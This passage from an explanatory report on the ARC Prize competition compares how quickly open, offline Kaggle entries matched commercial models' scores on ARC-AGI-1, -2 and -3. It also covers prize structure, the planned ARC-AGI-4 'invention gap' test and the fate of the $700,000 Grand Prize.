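#### Milestone prizes

ARC Prize also introduced the two mid-competition awards in 2026. It says they are meant to inspire people to try new ideas and give them a reason to develop those ideas further. The awards also let entrants use other people's code sooner. NVARC had to wait until the following year's contest to build on the ARChitects' work, whereas an entrant in 2026 could read the first milestone winners' code in June and use it before November.

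### How long open entries took to catch up

In each generation of the test, commercial models reached a high score before open entries running on Kaggle's machines did. The table gives rough limits on the delay, because contest scores become official only after the deadline and the two groups are usually tested on different hidden sets.

| Test and score | Commercial systems | Open, offline entries | Delay |
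|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 85% | December 2024 | Not reached in a contest | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-2, 85% | Between December 2025 and March 2026 | By 2 November 2026 | At most 7 to 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% | 3 September 2026 | By 2 November 2026 | At most 2 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, 100% | November 2026 | Not reached | Unknown |

Open entries had reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 when o3 passed the target. ARC Prize replaced the puzzles three months later, so open entries never had the chance to catch up in a contest.

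ARC-AGI-2 is the best comparison. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed its top verified score as 54%, from a system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro. By March 2026, The Decoder described the test as effectively saturated. If that means scores of at least 85%, commercial systems reached that level between December and March, and the four successful contest teams reached it later, by early November.

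Those teams had far less to spend. Poetiq's system cost about $30 per puzzle, roughly 150 times as much as NVARC's. In its December 2025 analysis, ARC Prize judged that reaching 85% on such puzzles was now mostly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required new scientific ideas. Less than a year later, four teams had reached 85% offline on Kaggle's hardware. Either the new ideas came quickly or efficiency was more of an engineering problem than ARC Prize had thought.

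How open entries compare with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the test setup. ARC Prize published Astra's score of 62.7% in the Standard harness on 3 September, and Tufa Labs had passed that score by the deadline two months later, on a different set of hidden games. But Astra had already scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and no open entry has come close to that. It is too early to conclude from two months that open entries are catching up faster than before.

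### ARC-AGI-4 and the unclaimed $700,000

The Foundation is working on its next test, ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that it hopes to launch the test in the first quarter of 2027 and wants to measure an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation. None of them explains what a task would look like.

Such a test may be hard to reconcile with the earlier principle that ordinary people should find the tasks easy. The Foundation could check a puzzle or a game by seeing whether at least two untrained people had solved it. Far fewer people can produce a new idea on demand, and a computer cannot score originality as simply as it counts moves. The designers will need either to test a modest kind of invention that most people can manage, such as finding an unexpected use for an object, or to set a different standard of human performance.

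The tests also become outdated faster than they used to. ARC-AGI-1 lasted more than five years before the Foundation replaced it. ARC-AGI-2 was a year old when ARC-AGI-3 came out, and ARC-AGI-4 would follow about a year later. Chollet has said that AGI will be here when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, the time it takes models to master each new test matters more than any one score.

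The Foundation has promised that the $700,000 Grand Prize will continue but has not said on which test. After 2024, it dropped ARC-AGI-1 and offered the prize for a harder test, but after 2025, it kept ARC-AGI-2 for another year alongside the new games. Because 2026 was to be the final year of the ARC-AGI-2 track, the Foundation guaranteed that the track's Grand Prize would go to the best team, whether or not anyone reached 85%.

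If the Foundation follows the second pattern, there will be an ARC-AGI-3 track in 2027, and entrants can keep improving their existing agents. The commercial models' perfect score would not rule this out, since the ARC-AGI-2 track ran for most of 2026 after The Decoder had called that test saturated. In its report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize also promised to hold the competition every year until a public solution beats the benchmark, and none has beaten ARC-AGI-3. But it had made a similar promise about ARC-AGI in December 2024, three months before it replaced ARC-AGI-1.
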